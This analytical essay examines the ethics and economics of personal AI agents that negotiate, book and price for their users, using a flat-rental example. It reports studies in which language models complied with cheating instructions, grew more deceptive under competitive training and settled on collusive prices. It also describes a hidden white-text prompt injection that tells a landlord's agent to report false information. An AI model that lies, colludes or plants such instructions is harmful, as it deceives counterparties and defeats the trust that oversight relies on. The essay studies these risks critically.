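If Dana's agent is perfectly loyal to her and lies well, it could leave Ms Hale worse off than a platform agent that only tries to close the deal. Kapoor and colleagues argue that agent advocates, with suitable safety rules and governance, would be a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This is doubtful for counterparties like Ms Hale unless the rules specifically protect them. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that advocates do not solve the problem of malicious users.

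A simple argument for giving a loyal agent considerable latitude is that it may do for its user whatever the user may do herself. Dana may open with a low offer and keep her limit to herself, and a friend who does these things at her request does nothing wrong, so her agent may do them too. Stricter rules for agents would put the people who use them at a disadvantage to people who haggle in person, and some people will use an agent because they are bad at haggling. The law of agency has a similar starting point. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a legal encyclopedia that describes an agent's authority as generally covering any act that the principal may lawfully perform.

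The argument also limits what an agent may do. If Dana has no right to tell a particular lie, she cannot pass that right to her agent, so the agent could tell the lie only if its role gave it a permission that she lacks. People sometimes claim that lawyers have such a permission because their job is to take one side. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum rejects this claim in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). On his view, a role cannot by itself make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, and neither can renaming the act in the profession's terms. Someone who believes a lawyer's false statement still has a false belief, even if the lawyer calls the statement zealous advocacy. Competition can justify some rough treatment if the people who receive it have good reason to accept the rules, as boxers do, but an employer's instructions do not give them such a reason.

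Dana's agent may not be entitled to do everything she may do herself, because what is acceptable can depend on how often it can be done. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises this point about existing law: an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. A renter who makes one half-serious offer to see how a landlord reacts does little damage. If agents made such offers on 2,000 flats a night, landlords would stop taking even sincere offers seriously.

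### How lawyers serve rivals under one rule

Lawyers are a useful precedent because they work for opposing clients while following common rules. States adopt their own versions of the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which covers what lawyers tell people other than their clients. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's version, *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others*, prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires them to disclose a material fact when this is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids it.

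Professional rules for lawyers work much like a baseline standard. A client can ask for a tough lawyer or a patient one, but can't instruct either to lie. Clients lose little by this, since the other side's lawyer is under the same restriction.

The rule requires less candour than it first seems to. Hope C. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia's bar association, concludes that it "permits a degree of guile". A lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. The official comment in the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Transactions with Persons other than Clients* adds that, by convention, people negotiating ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value as statements of material fact. The Legal Ethics Project, an advice column for lawyers, considers a buyer's lawyer who has authority to pay $15 a share and wants to say that $12 is "all I will offer". It cites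 the same comment, which treats a party's intentions about what it will accept in the same way as estimates of price.

The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* distinguishes a negotiating position from a specific, verifiable falsehood. A lawyer may exaggerate what a client's claim is worth, but may not misstate a cost or refer to evidence that does not exist.

The allowance for bluffing is harder to apply to personal agents, because it depends on a convention that both sides understand. Two lawyers know that "all I will offer" may not be true, but Ms Hale might be letting out a flat for the first time and reading the messages herself, so she may not know the convention. The rule also applies only to what a lawyer knows, and it isn't obvious what an agent knows when it has access to ten years of its principal's email.

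### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose the law as a further limit on loyalty. A "law-following AI" is an agent designed to refuse illegal acts, even when its principal orders them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when this serves its principal. A henchman would avoid offences that are easy to detect and trace, because they might cost the principal money, but it would invent a rival offer if Ms Hale had no way to check it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for henchmen.

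*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues rests on orthodox agency law. A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and cannot escape liability by pointing to the order. The law developed on the assumption that agents have legal obligations of their own, which stops principals from using them to shift harm onto others. Software currently has no such obligations. O'Keefe and colleagues would create them and require designers to build in compliance. They compare this to company law, under which companies can exist only for lawful purposes and directors breach their own duties if they intentionally make the company break the law.

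O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when to require it elsewhere. They care more about the core of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law than about niche rules, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risks. So they do not claim that every flat-hunting agent must follow every law.

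Many offences also depend on what the offender knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A person commits this offence only if they know the statement is false or are reckless about whether it is, and people disagree about whether software can know anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may not matter here, because an agent complies with the prohibition if it never makes false or misleading statements when trying to obtain someone's property. Another option is to ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected to happen.

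Participants in the workshop, which O'Keefe helped to organise, raised further difficulties. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and an agent that always complied would enforce some rules more aggressively than legislators intended. Designers would have to decide whether agents should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime than women and refuse a man's request that it would grant a woman, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

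### Four cases in one negotiation

Dana's agent tells Ms Hale that Dana won't pay more than £1,350, although her limit is £1,450. Ms Hale's agent has read her repair emails and keeps quiet about a boiler that failed three times last winter. Dana's agent claims that another landlord has offered her a flat for £1,320. Finally, Dana's agent hides white text on a white background in her application, telling any agent that reads it to report that the other applicants have withdrawn. The four views give these answers:

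| | Whatever the principal may do | Roles grant no licence | The lawyers' rule | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff about the limit | Allowed | Allowed if the other side has reason to accept bluffing | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| Silence about the boiler | Allowed unless the landlord has a duty to tell | Depends on the harm | Usually allowed, unless it assists a fraud | Depends on letting law |
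| Invented offer | Allowed only if Dana may tell this lie | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it is illegal |
| Hidden text | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden if it conveys a falsehood | Depends on computer and fraud law |

The wording of the bluff matters. "Dana won't pay more than £1,350" states an intention, whereas "Dana earns too little to pay more" makes a claim that her payslips could disprove, so it fails Arizona's test. Law-following could be stricter than the lawyers' rule if it used the offence without the requirement of knowledge. A false statement of Dana's limit might then count as a false statement made to obtain property, assuming that a tenancy is property. Her agent can avoid this problem by writing "Dana offers £1,350", which is true and doesn't reveal her limit. A baseline standard could therefore forbid bluffs about limits with little disadvantage, provided that it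 bound agents on both sides.

Silence about the boiler is harder to judge, because disclosure duties vary from place to place. The lawyers' rule lets Ms Hale's agent stay quiet in some cases, but if Piotr asks whether the boiler works and Ms Hale writes back that it is fine, her agent cannot repeat or confirm this, because affirming someone else's statement that it knows is false is also a misrepresentation. How dangerous the fault is also matters morally. An unreliable boiler means some cold showers, but one that leaks carbon monoxide could kill someone, and no instruction from Ms Hale could excuse her agent's silence about that. Here it is better to ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have expected than what the agent "really" knew, and the three repair emails were enough to meet that test.

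The invented offer is the easiest of the four to judge. It is specific, someone could in principle verify it, and its only purpose is to make Ms Hale act on a false belief. If Dana may not tell the lie herself, loyalty gives her agent no reason to tell it. The law is the least reliable protection, since such a lie might not be illegal everywhere.

The older rules don't fit the hidden text well. Model Rule 4.1 concerns false statements to a person. It fits well enough if Ms Hale's agent tells her that the others have withdrawn, because Dana's agent has then conveyed a falsehood through hers. But the text could instead have been an instruction to disclose the lowest rent Ms Hale would accept. The rule doesn't cover that, because a command is neither true nor false. Such a command is arguably worse than a lie, because Ms Hale can doubt what Dana says, whereas the hidden command is meant to take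 control of the agent she relies on.

Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses for this problem, independent services that would carry transactions between agents, stop them from manipulating each other with planted instructions, and give victims some recourse. Ordinary persuasion should remain legal. An open note to Ms Hale's agent saying that Dana is quiet and has good references is fine, but text that Ms Hale cannot see, or that poses as her instruction, is not.

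### What providers' published rules ask for

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe that AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. OpenAI, for example, has a hard rule on legality, but it doesn't cover lies that are legal. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer to the lawyers' rule. Under it, the model should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not represent that party's interests. On a natural reading, this forbids the invented offer and the hidden text, but how it applies to the boiler is less clear.

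### Who asks for dishonesty, and who refuses

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether the machine complies. In the main task, a standard test of honesty, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

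In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Some of the others had to write explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. Another group chose example data to train the program, and about half chose the honest data. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Results were very similar in a second study, where 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

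Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that cheating feels worse when people have to request it explicitly. People who write out a false rule know that they are asking for a lie, while people who turn a dial towards profit can get one without asking for it. The 15% figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. The finding is still a concern for personal agents, because an instruction like "get me the flat for as little as you can" resembles the dial more than the written rule.

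The next experiments used ordinary language, which is how people instruct personal agents. About 390 principals wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for more of it from machines than from people. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying.

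A further study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. This time, principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Across both tasks, machines followed roughly 60% to 95% of the instructions for full cheating, while people followed about 25% to 40%.

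The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so we cannot infer from these figures how often Duet or Dots would lie to a landlord. The tasks also had no counterparty who could ask questions or become suspicious, and the stakes were a few cents. The difference between people and machines matters more than the exact rates. Someone who wants a dishonest negotiator may have to ask several people before one agrees, and that reluctance has protected counterparties without a written rule. Delegating to agents removes this protection unless designers build in an equivalent.

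Köbis and colleagues also tested ways to reduce compliance with dishonest requests. They added one of three messages, either to the system's background instructions or to the end of the user's message. The messages were a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit prohibition on misreporting. The prohibition worked best when placed at the end of the user's message. In the dice task, only that version stopped the three newer models from mostly complying. A general instruction to be honest may therefore not be enough for a baseline standard. Writing a separate warning for every task is impractical, so developers would have to train or test agents on particular forms of dishonesty, such as inventing an offer.

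Customers may not welcome the change. In a supplementary study, principals chose among agents after seeing how each had reported earlier rolls. They preferred the dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

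## Why users choosing separately may not produce the standard they would all prefer

In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent for themselves preferred a dishonest one, but they might still prefer that nobody had one. Dana may get a lower rent if only her agent can invent a rival offer. But if every renter's agent does it, Ms Hale stops believing any of them, and a renter with a real offer from another landlord can no longer use it to bargain.

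This is a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have had. For personal agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. An aggressive agent, meaning one that pushes for more at other people's expense, does better for its principal than a restrained one when everyone else's agent is restrained.
2. It also does better when everyone else's agent is aggressive, so nobody gains by holding back alone.
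3. Each principal can choose an aggressive agent and cannot stop others from doing the same.
4. When everyone has an aggressive agent, everyone is worse off than if nobody had one.
5. So principals who would all prefer restraint need a rule that binds all of them.

Providers already advertise what an agent can gain for its own user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises an agent that can negotiate for its user, with results such as "selling a car for more". If one Muse user sells a car to another, the buyer pays whatever extra the seller gets.

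### Two growers and their agents

Economists have studied a version of this problem in companies that hire managers. They use the term strategic delegation for giving an agent aims that differ from one's own in order to change how rivals respond. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (John Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about sales. Rivals expect that manager to sell a lot whatever they do, so they cut their own output to keep the price from falling too far.

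Suppose two growers sell identical crates of strawberries at the same market. The crates cost nothing to produce, and the price of each in pounds is 15 minus the total number of crates the two growers bring. Each grower has an agent that decides how many to bring. The agents decide at the same time, but each knows what the other is trying to achieve.

A restrained agent tries to earn as much profit as possible. If it brings x crates and the other grower brings q, its profit is x(15 − x − q). This is zero when x is 0 or 15 − q and peaks halfway between, so the agent brings half of 15 − q. Two restrained agents bring 5 crates each, because 5 is half of 15 − 5.

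An aggressive agent acts as if each crate earned £3 more than it does, so the 15 in its calculation becomes 18 and it brings half of 18 − q. Against a restrained agent, it brings 7 crates and the restrained agent brings 4. Two aggressive agents bring 6 each. The table shows the results, including the buyers' surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they actually pay.

| Aggressive agents | Crates | Price | Growers' profits | Buyers' surplus |
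|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | £5 | £25 and £25 | £50 |
| One | 7 and 4 | £4 | £28 and £16 | £60.50 |
| Both | 6 and 6 | £3 | £18 and £18 | £72 |

Each grower earns more with an aggressive agent, whatever the other grower does. An aggressive agent earns its grower £28 instead of £25 against a restrained agent, and £18 instead of £16 against an aggressive one. Both growers therefore choose aggression and earn £18 each, when they could have earned £25. If each grower could pick any amount for the agent to add, they would still end up at £3, the only amount at which neither would want to change, given what the other had picked.

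### What the buyers lose

The growers now have a good reason to want a rule against aggressive agents, because it would raise their combined profit by £14, from £36 to £50. But fewer crates would reach the market and each would cost £2 more, which would cut the buyers' surplus by £22 and leave growers and buyers together £8 worse off.

So the collective-action argument can be correct about a group and still be a bad reason to let that group write the rule. Here, "all" means both growers, and the buyers have no say in the standard. Competition law restricts many such agreements for that reason. How people outside a negotiation could be represented in it is a question of legitimacy.

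Dana and Piotr are in the growers' position when they bid for the same flat. A rule that renters' agents must not outbid each other would benefit them both at Ms Hale's expense. A ban on invented offers, by contrast, would benefit both Ms Hale and renters as a whole, because she could believe them. The only losers would be renters who could have deceived her while most others stayed honest.

### Whether rivals can see the instructions

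The growers' example depends on each agent knowing what the other is trying to achieve. Suppose one grower secretly makes her agent aggressive. The other agent expects an ordinary competitor and brings 5 crates. Hers brings 6.5, which is half of 18 − 5, so the price falls to £3.50 and she earns £22.75, less than the £25 she would have earned if she had left her agent unchanged. Aggression raises a grower's earnings in this example only by making the rival back down, and the rival has no reason to do so if it doesn't know her agent is aggressive.

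If instructions are secret, the growers also won't both stay aggressive. A grower who expects the other to bring 6 crates earns the most, £20.25, by bringing 4.5, so she would tell her agent to go back to maximising profit. With hidden instructions and a single market day, the two growers end up bringing 5 crates each without any rule.

Rivals can sometimes infer each other's private instructions from the results, such as extra crates on the same stall every Saturday. A provider's reputation may reveal more than any one user's instructions, since millions of people can learn how its agents usually bargain. It may also be more credible, because a grower could show her rival an aggressive instruction and delete it a minute later, while a company can't retrain a model that quickly.

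At present, though, the other side may not know that it is dealing with an agent, in which case it cannot check the agent's instructions. According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, Instinct does not identify itself to websites and uses them as its human user would. Fingerprint sells software for detecting such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Strategic delegation can favour restraint over aggression, even when rivals know each other's aims. Fershtman and Judd found that the result reverses when companies sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. Each owner then wants a manager who cares less about sales and keeps prices high, because rivals respond by raising theirs. The owners gain, but buyers pay higher prices, and a standard that tested agents only for aggression would not detect this harm.

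Growers could also show restraint without an outside rule if their agents could read each other's instructions. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this can work when each player submits a program that can read the other's. Each grower could submit a program that brings 5 crates if the other program is identical to it, and is otherwise aggressive. If both do, they earn £25 each. A grower who submits anything else faces an aggressive agent and can earn at most £18, so neither gains by switching.

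The same device could benefit the growers at the buyers' expense. If the program had each grower sell 3.75 crates instead of 5, the price would rise to £7.50 and each grower would earn about £28.13. The buyers' surplus would also fall to about £28.13, a little over half its level under ordinary competition.

It would also be hard to use with current agents. A language model's behaviour depends on its training and on everything it reads, so two agents with identical instructions may act differently. Dana also has good reason to keep her instructions private, because if Ms Hale's agent could read them to check for dishonesty, it would also find out that Dana can pay £1,450.

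### Dealing with the same people again

Growers who meet every Saturday have another way to restrain each other. Each can hold back for as long as the other does, and switch to aggression permanently after the first breach. A grower who breaks the arrangement gains £3 once, by earning £28 instead of £25, but loses £7 in every later market, where both growers earn £18 instead of £25. If there is a 30% chance of another market after each one, she can expect about 0.43 more markets, so her expected loss is about £3, the same as her gain. If the chance is higher than 30%, she can expect to earn more by keeping to the arrangement.

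That is a low threshold, and many people who trade regularly probably meet it, but Dana and Ms Hale don't. They may never deal with each other again if the negotiation fails, and if Ms Hale later discovers that the rival offer was invented, she has little way to warn other landlords about Dana.

Providers deal with the same landlords, shops and restaurants every day, so their reputations could discourage lying. Landlords who caught one company's agents lying might stop believing any of that company's agents, which would give the company a reason to prevent lies. But this works only if landlords can tell which company's agent wrote to them. It would also hurt honest users, who would lose credibility because of other people's lies.

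### A table every 0.4 seconds

An aggressive agent can gain by being the first to reach something scarce, even if no rival notices it and backs down.

In September 2026, CNN reported that an investor had asked the AI agent Instinct to find a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a sought-after New York restaurant that takes bookings through the app Resy. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, quotes CNN's report that the agent searched "hundreds of times every hour of the day". According to a PYMNTS article written to promote tools for handling agents, the agent checked every ten minutes, and sent a request every 0.4 seconds around the time new tables became available. Its log reportedly showed about 200 requests an hour. At the faster rate, 200 requests take 80 seconds, so the bursts were probably short.

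Resy deactivated the investor's account and cancelled his future reservations. According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, he found out when he tried to book a meal with his parents. Resy later restored the account but said it does not allow outside bots. Jackson dates the ban to August, while ynet and Fingerprint place the episode in September.

Persistence can work, though the investor did not get his table. *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, in The Indian Express, describes a reporter asking both Muse and Dots to book a 12-seat Californian restaurant where someone else had always taken every slot before he could. Both agents failed repeatedly, but his Dot eventually reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November.

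This creates a collective-action problem, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose 100 people want one of 12 tables, a table is worth £50 to whoever gets it, and running a tireless agent costs £2. If nobody runs one, each person has a 12% chance of a table, which is worth £6. If one person does, she is almost certain to get a table and comes out £48 ahead. If all 100 do, everyone's chance is 12% again and their expected gain falls to £4 after paying for the agent, but anyone who then gave up their agent would get nothing.

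When growers' agents compete aggressively, more strawberries reach the market and buyers pay less. Aggressive competition between diners' agents produces nothing for anyone else, because the restaurant still has 12 tables. A limit on how often agents may send requests would save everyone £2 and harm nobody, except perhaps the companies that sell the agents.

In practice, people do not start with equal chances. Someone who can sit at a computer at noon has an advantage over a nurse on shift, and an agent could give the nurse a better chance. A ban on all agents would remove that benefit, but a limit of one request a minute would preserve much of it, because the agent could still watch for a table while she worked.

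Restaurants may also lose from the race. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes a San Francisco restaurant where a month of tables disappeared in about 90 seconds. He suspected bots but could not show they were responsible. He also quotes Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of a New York restaurant, as saying that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. Resy found that bots and brokers failed to show up four times as often as its users overall and cancelled late twice as often. But these figures predate current personal agents, and brokers who book tables to resell them have different motives from people who want dinner.

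Some restaurant owners respond to agents in ways that affect people without them. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, quotes the co-owner of a London restaurant who says he would get rid of online booking if he could. Another London owner is making it easier to get a table by phone. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* adds, from the same report, that Resy has had to block many accounts over bookings at 4 Charles Prime Rib. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how many tables personal agents take, but they suggest that the race can harm people who never joined it.

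### Dishonesty that nobody requested

In the examples so far, the aggression came from someone's instructions or from an agent pushing hard to complete a task. It can also come from training. *Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and James Zou, 2025) examines this in language models that compete for an audience's approval.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three simulated contests. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories. Another language model played the audience members and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the models also learned from the reasons the simulated audience gave. El and Zou then checked whether the trained models' messages contained more falsehoods or other harmful content.

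The training made the models more successful but less honest, even though they had explicit instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

These are relative changes, so the rise of 188.6% may have started from a low rate. The audiences were simulated, and the contests did not reproduce how real customers may complain or shop elsewhere when they discover that a pitch was false. The models were also much smaller than those behind Duet or Dots.

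If every seller trained a model in this way, most of the gains in sales would cancel out, because a customer who chooses one seller's pitch turns down another's. The extra deception would remain, even if no seller wanted that outcome. Similarly, a company that trains its agent on which messages get the best rents could teach it to mislead landlords without anyone deciding that it should. A standard that only stops principals from requesting lies would not prevent this, so someone would also have to test what the agents do after training.

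### Changing the choice of agent

If the problem starts when people choose their agents, a rule could apply at that point. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose this in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They treat the choice of model, instructions and tools as a game that people play before their agents meet. A mediator, such as the platform where the agents deal with each other, would change that game by limiting the options, recommending certain choices or paying people to make them.

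In the first example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models and the tool raise the total value of the deal, but they cost money, and the tool also gives the second party a larger share. Choosing separately, both parties use cheap models and the second adds the tool. Each ends up with 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, the first party would get 3.91 and the second 4.23, so both would be better off, though the first by only 0.01.

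Madmon and Tennenholtz then suppose that the platform bans the tool. Both parties still choose cheap models, and they end up with 4.62 and 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the ban doesn't produce the result both would have preferred, and it leaves the second party 0.05 worse off. The first party's gain of 0.72 would easily cover that loss, but only if somebody made the first party compensate the second. The example is invented, but a real ban could do similar harm. A tool that looks up rents might be the only thing that lets Dana bargain on equal terms with a company that owns 5,000 flats, and banning it could raise the total while making her poorer.

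Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested the idea on bargaining data from GLEE, a benchmark in which pairs of language models take turns making offers under dozens of conditions that differ in, for example, how long the models may bargain and what each knows. The researchers averaged the results for every pairing of 13 models and asked which model each party would choose. Without a mediator, the party that moved first would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined score of about 0.073.

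They first limited both parties to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version. The parties then chose a different pair, and the combined score rose by about 11%. Next, they allowed all 13 models, but the platform recommended pairs and gave vouchers to parties who followed the recommendation. This raised the score by about 30%, with vouchers worth about 10% of the original total.

These gains depended on the mediator having a lot of data about the models. If the outdated Gemini model stayed on the list, both parties might choose it and do worse than with no restriction. A platform that picked its list without such data could easily make things worse, and one that sells models would be tempted to pick its own. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The score counts only the two bargaining parties, so a pair of agents that struck better deals by burdening the neighbours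 would look like an improvement.

Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise several of these problems: markets may correct themselves, intervention can stifle innovation, and a mediator may make some people worse off. They propose identifying when a mediator is needed, and either including outsiders' interests in the calculation or requiring that nobody loses. That would be an improvement, but someone still has to decide which outsiders count and how much.

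They also give an example where people need help agreeing on a method, but no one has to be restrained. Two parties must choose whether their agents will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. One prefers language and the other the format, but both lose if they choose differently. A mediator can promise either party a bonus if it chooses language and the other does not. If the bonus is large enough, both choose language and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator can make this fair by tossing a coin to decide which method to recommend. Many technical choices are probably like this, and they need much less enforcement than a ban on lying, because nobody gains by breaking an agreed format.

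### Where competition works

There is also a case for leaving users to choose. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition between self-interested AI providers can serve users who want different things. In their mathematical model, each provider decides how its AI system will converse with users, and each user then picks a provider, asks questions and decides what to do. Providers care about what users decide, so a drug company's medical assistant, for example, might favour the company's own products.

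The central assumption is that the providers' biases cancel out. Suppose one provider earns commissions from large landlords and another from small ones, but both also benefit when Dana finds a flat that suits her. If we add their interests together, the preferences about landlords cancel and Dana's interest is left. Anything that is better for her must then be better for at least one of the providers, and that provider has a reason to offer it. Collina and colleagues assume that the biases cancel at least approximately for every user and that each provider's interests can be separated user by user.

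The paper proves that, under these conditions, when providers can personalise their systems, every user does about as well as with a perfectly loyal provider that knew only what all the providers know. This guarantee still holds for existing users when a new user with unusual preferences arrives. It can fail if providers must offer everyone the same system. A provider might then withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though withholding it leaves every user worse off.

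Collina and colleagues also checked whether their central assumption about differing biases is plausible. They used OpinionQA, a collection of opinion survey questions, and treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted combinations of the models' preferences came close to those of most groups, and closer as more models were added, though some groups were harder to match. This supports the assumption but doesn't test whether companies compete as their theory predicts.

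The model also assumes that users can tell which provider serves them best, perhaps after trying several. That is doubtful when an agent may hide a conflict of interest, since Dana never sees the flat that her agent left off her list. Still, the result is a good reason for a baseline standard to allow customisation, because a rule that made all agents alike could remove some of the competition that keeps providers useful to their users.

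The finding by Collina and colleagues is a much weaker reason to expect competition to restrain agents. In their model, each user's result depends on her own decision and the state of the world, but not on what other users do. That fits someone asking which treatment to take, but not someone competing for a flat. Collina and colleagues compare their finding to an older result in economics, in which companies that offer each customer a separate price undercut one another. The companies are worse off and their customers gain, much as the buyers gain when both growers' agents are aggressive.

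For personal agents, the providers are the companies and Dana and Piotr are their customers. Competition could well give each of them an agent that serves them faithfully, but they would still want the same flat, and each would have reason to choose the agent that got to the evening viewing first.

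## When cooperation between agents becomes collusion

Collusion is when parties who should compete coordinate at the expense of outsiders or counterparties. The deal in which Dana's agent withdraws so that Piotr's can push the rent down would be collusion.

Some legitimate behaviour looks much like collusion. In joint bargaining, several people negotiate openly as one party, as when forty tenants of the company with 5,000 flats ask the association's agent to negotiate next year's rent increase. In information pooling, people share what they know, but each decides alone what to offer. In parallel behaviour, agents act alike without any contact. If a new tram line opens, every landlord's agent nearby may raise the rent in the same week because each has read the same news.

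Prices that move together are weak evidence of collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) calculates that, in a standard model of two competing sellers, a seller that cares only about its immediate profit will still lower its price by 29% to 44% of the amount its rival does.

The hardest part of the definition is deciding who "should compete". The tenants' association and a group of landlords could both pool information about rents, and most people would object only to the landlords doing it.

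### Tenants who pool rents and landlords who do the same

A loss to someone else isn't enough to show collusion. Renters pay more if landlords use pooled rents to avoid undercutting one another, but a landlord also gets less when the association bargains well, as in any successful negotiation. A stricter test would count coordination as collusion only if it destroys value as well as moving it, as restraint did in the strawberry market, where buyers lost more than the growers gained. That test is too lenient, because it would allow Dana to withdraw and Piotr to pay £1,300 instead of £1,450. Piotr gains exactly what Ms Hale loses, and the flat still goes to the renter who values it most, but Ms Hale has a fair complaint because she thought the two renters were bidding independently.

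Market power explains more of the difference. If a few landlords own most of the flats near the hospital, a nurse who works there can't easily escape a rent that they all keep high. Forty tenants who join together to negotiate with a company that owns 5,000 flats still face a stronger party. But the same forty could seriously hurt Ms Hale, who has one flat, by all refusing to view it until she lowers the rent. Being tenants doesn't in itself excuse their coordination. An agent may also not know during a negotiation which side is stronger.

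Openness gives the other side a chance to respond. If the association announces that it speaks for forty tenants, the company can make a counter-offer or refuse to deal with it. Ms Hale can't respond to a pact she doesn't know about. But an agreement can be public and still be a cartel. Oil-exporting countries announce their production limits, and drivers still pay more for fuel because of them.

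Legal authorisation is the easiest criterion for an agent to check. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, US competition law does not forbid labour unions, and Swedish law provides for tenants' unions to negotiate rents. Where such laws apply, an agent doesn't have to decide who may stop competing. But legislatures still need reasons to grant permission, usually to do with cost and power, and the law may not cover a new kind of group.

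An open, legally permitted association that faces a stronger landlord passes all these tests except the crudest version of the first. A secret arrangement among landlords who dominate a neighbourhood fails them, and so does the pact between Dana and Piotr.

The same figures are also more dangerous when landlords have them. Landlords who expect one another to keep rents high need to know whether anyone has cut theirs, and they can find out from pooled rents. Most renters have no such arrangement to enforce. The association's data can still cause harm. Dana, who is still looking for a flat, told the association the rent at which she dropped out. A member bidding against her for the next flat could use that figure to offer £1,451 instead of the £1,500 he was willing to pay. The limits of people who are still bidding therefore need more protection than the rents on signed leases.

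### High prices that nobody asked for

The pact between Dana's and Piotr's agents requires one of them to propose it, but agents built on language models can reach high prices without any proposal. They have learned a lot about business from their training text, and they can pursue a broad goal such as long-run profit without being told how. Earlier pricing algorithms needed long and costly training, so companies were less likely to use the ones that had colluded in experiments.

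In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next round. The agents could not send messages, and their instructions did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, where neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

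The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to higher prices and to combined profits close to what a monopolist that owned both sellers would earn. A landlord could easily write similar instructions without intending to harm renters.

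Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but most of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's prices rose. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not determine its actions.

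### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Tran and Yu argue that high prices are not enough to show collusion. In a cartel, the threat of punishment keeps sellers from cutting their prices. To test for such a threat, they copy a simulated market partway through its run, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions.

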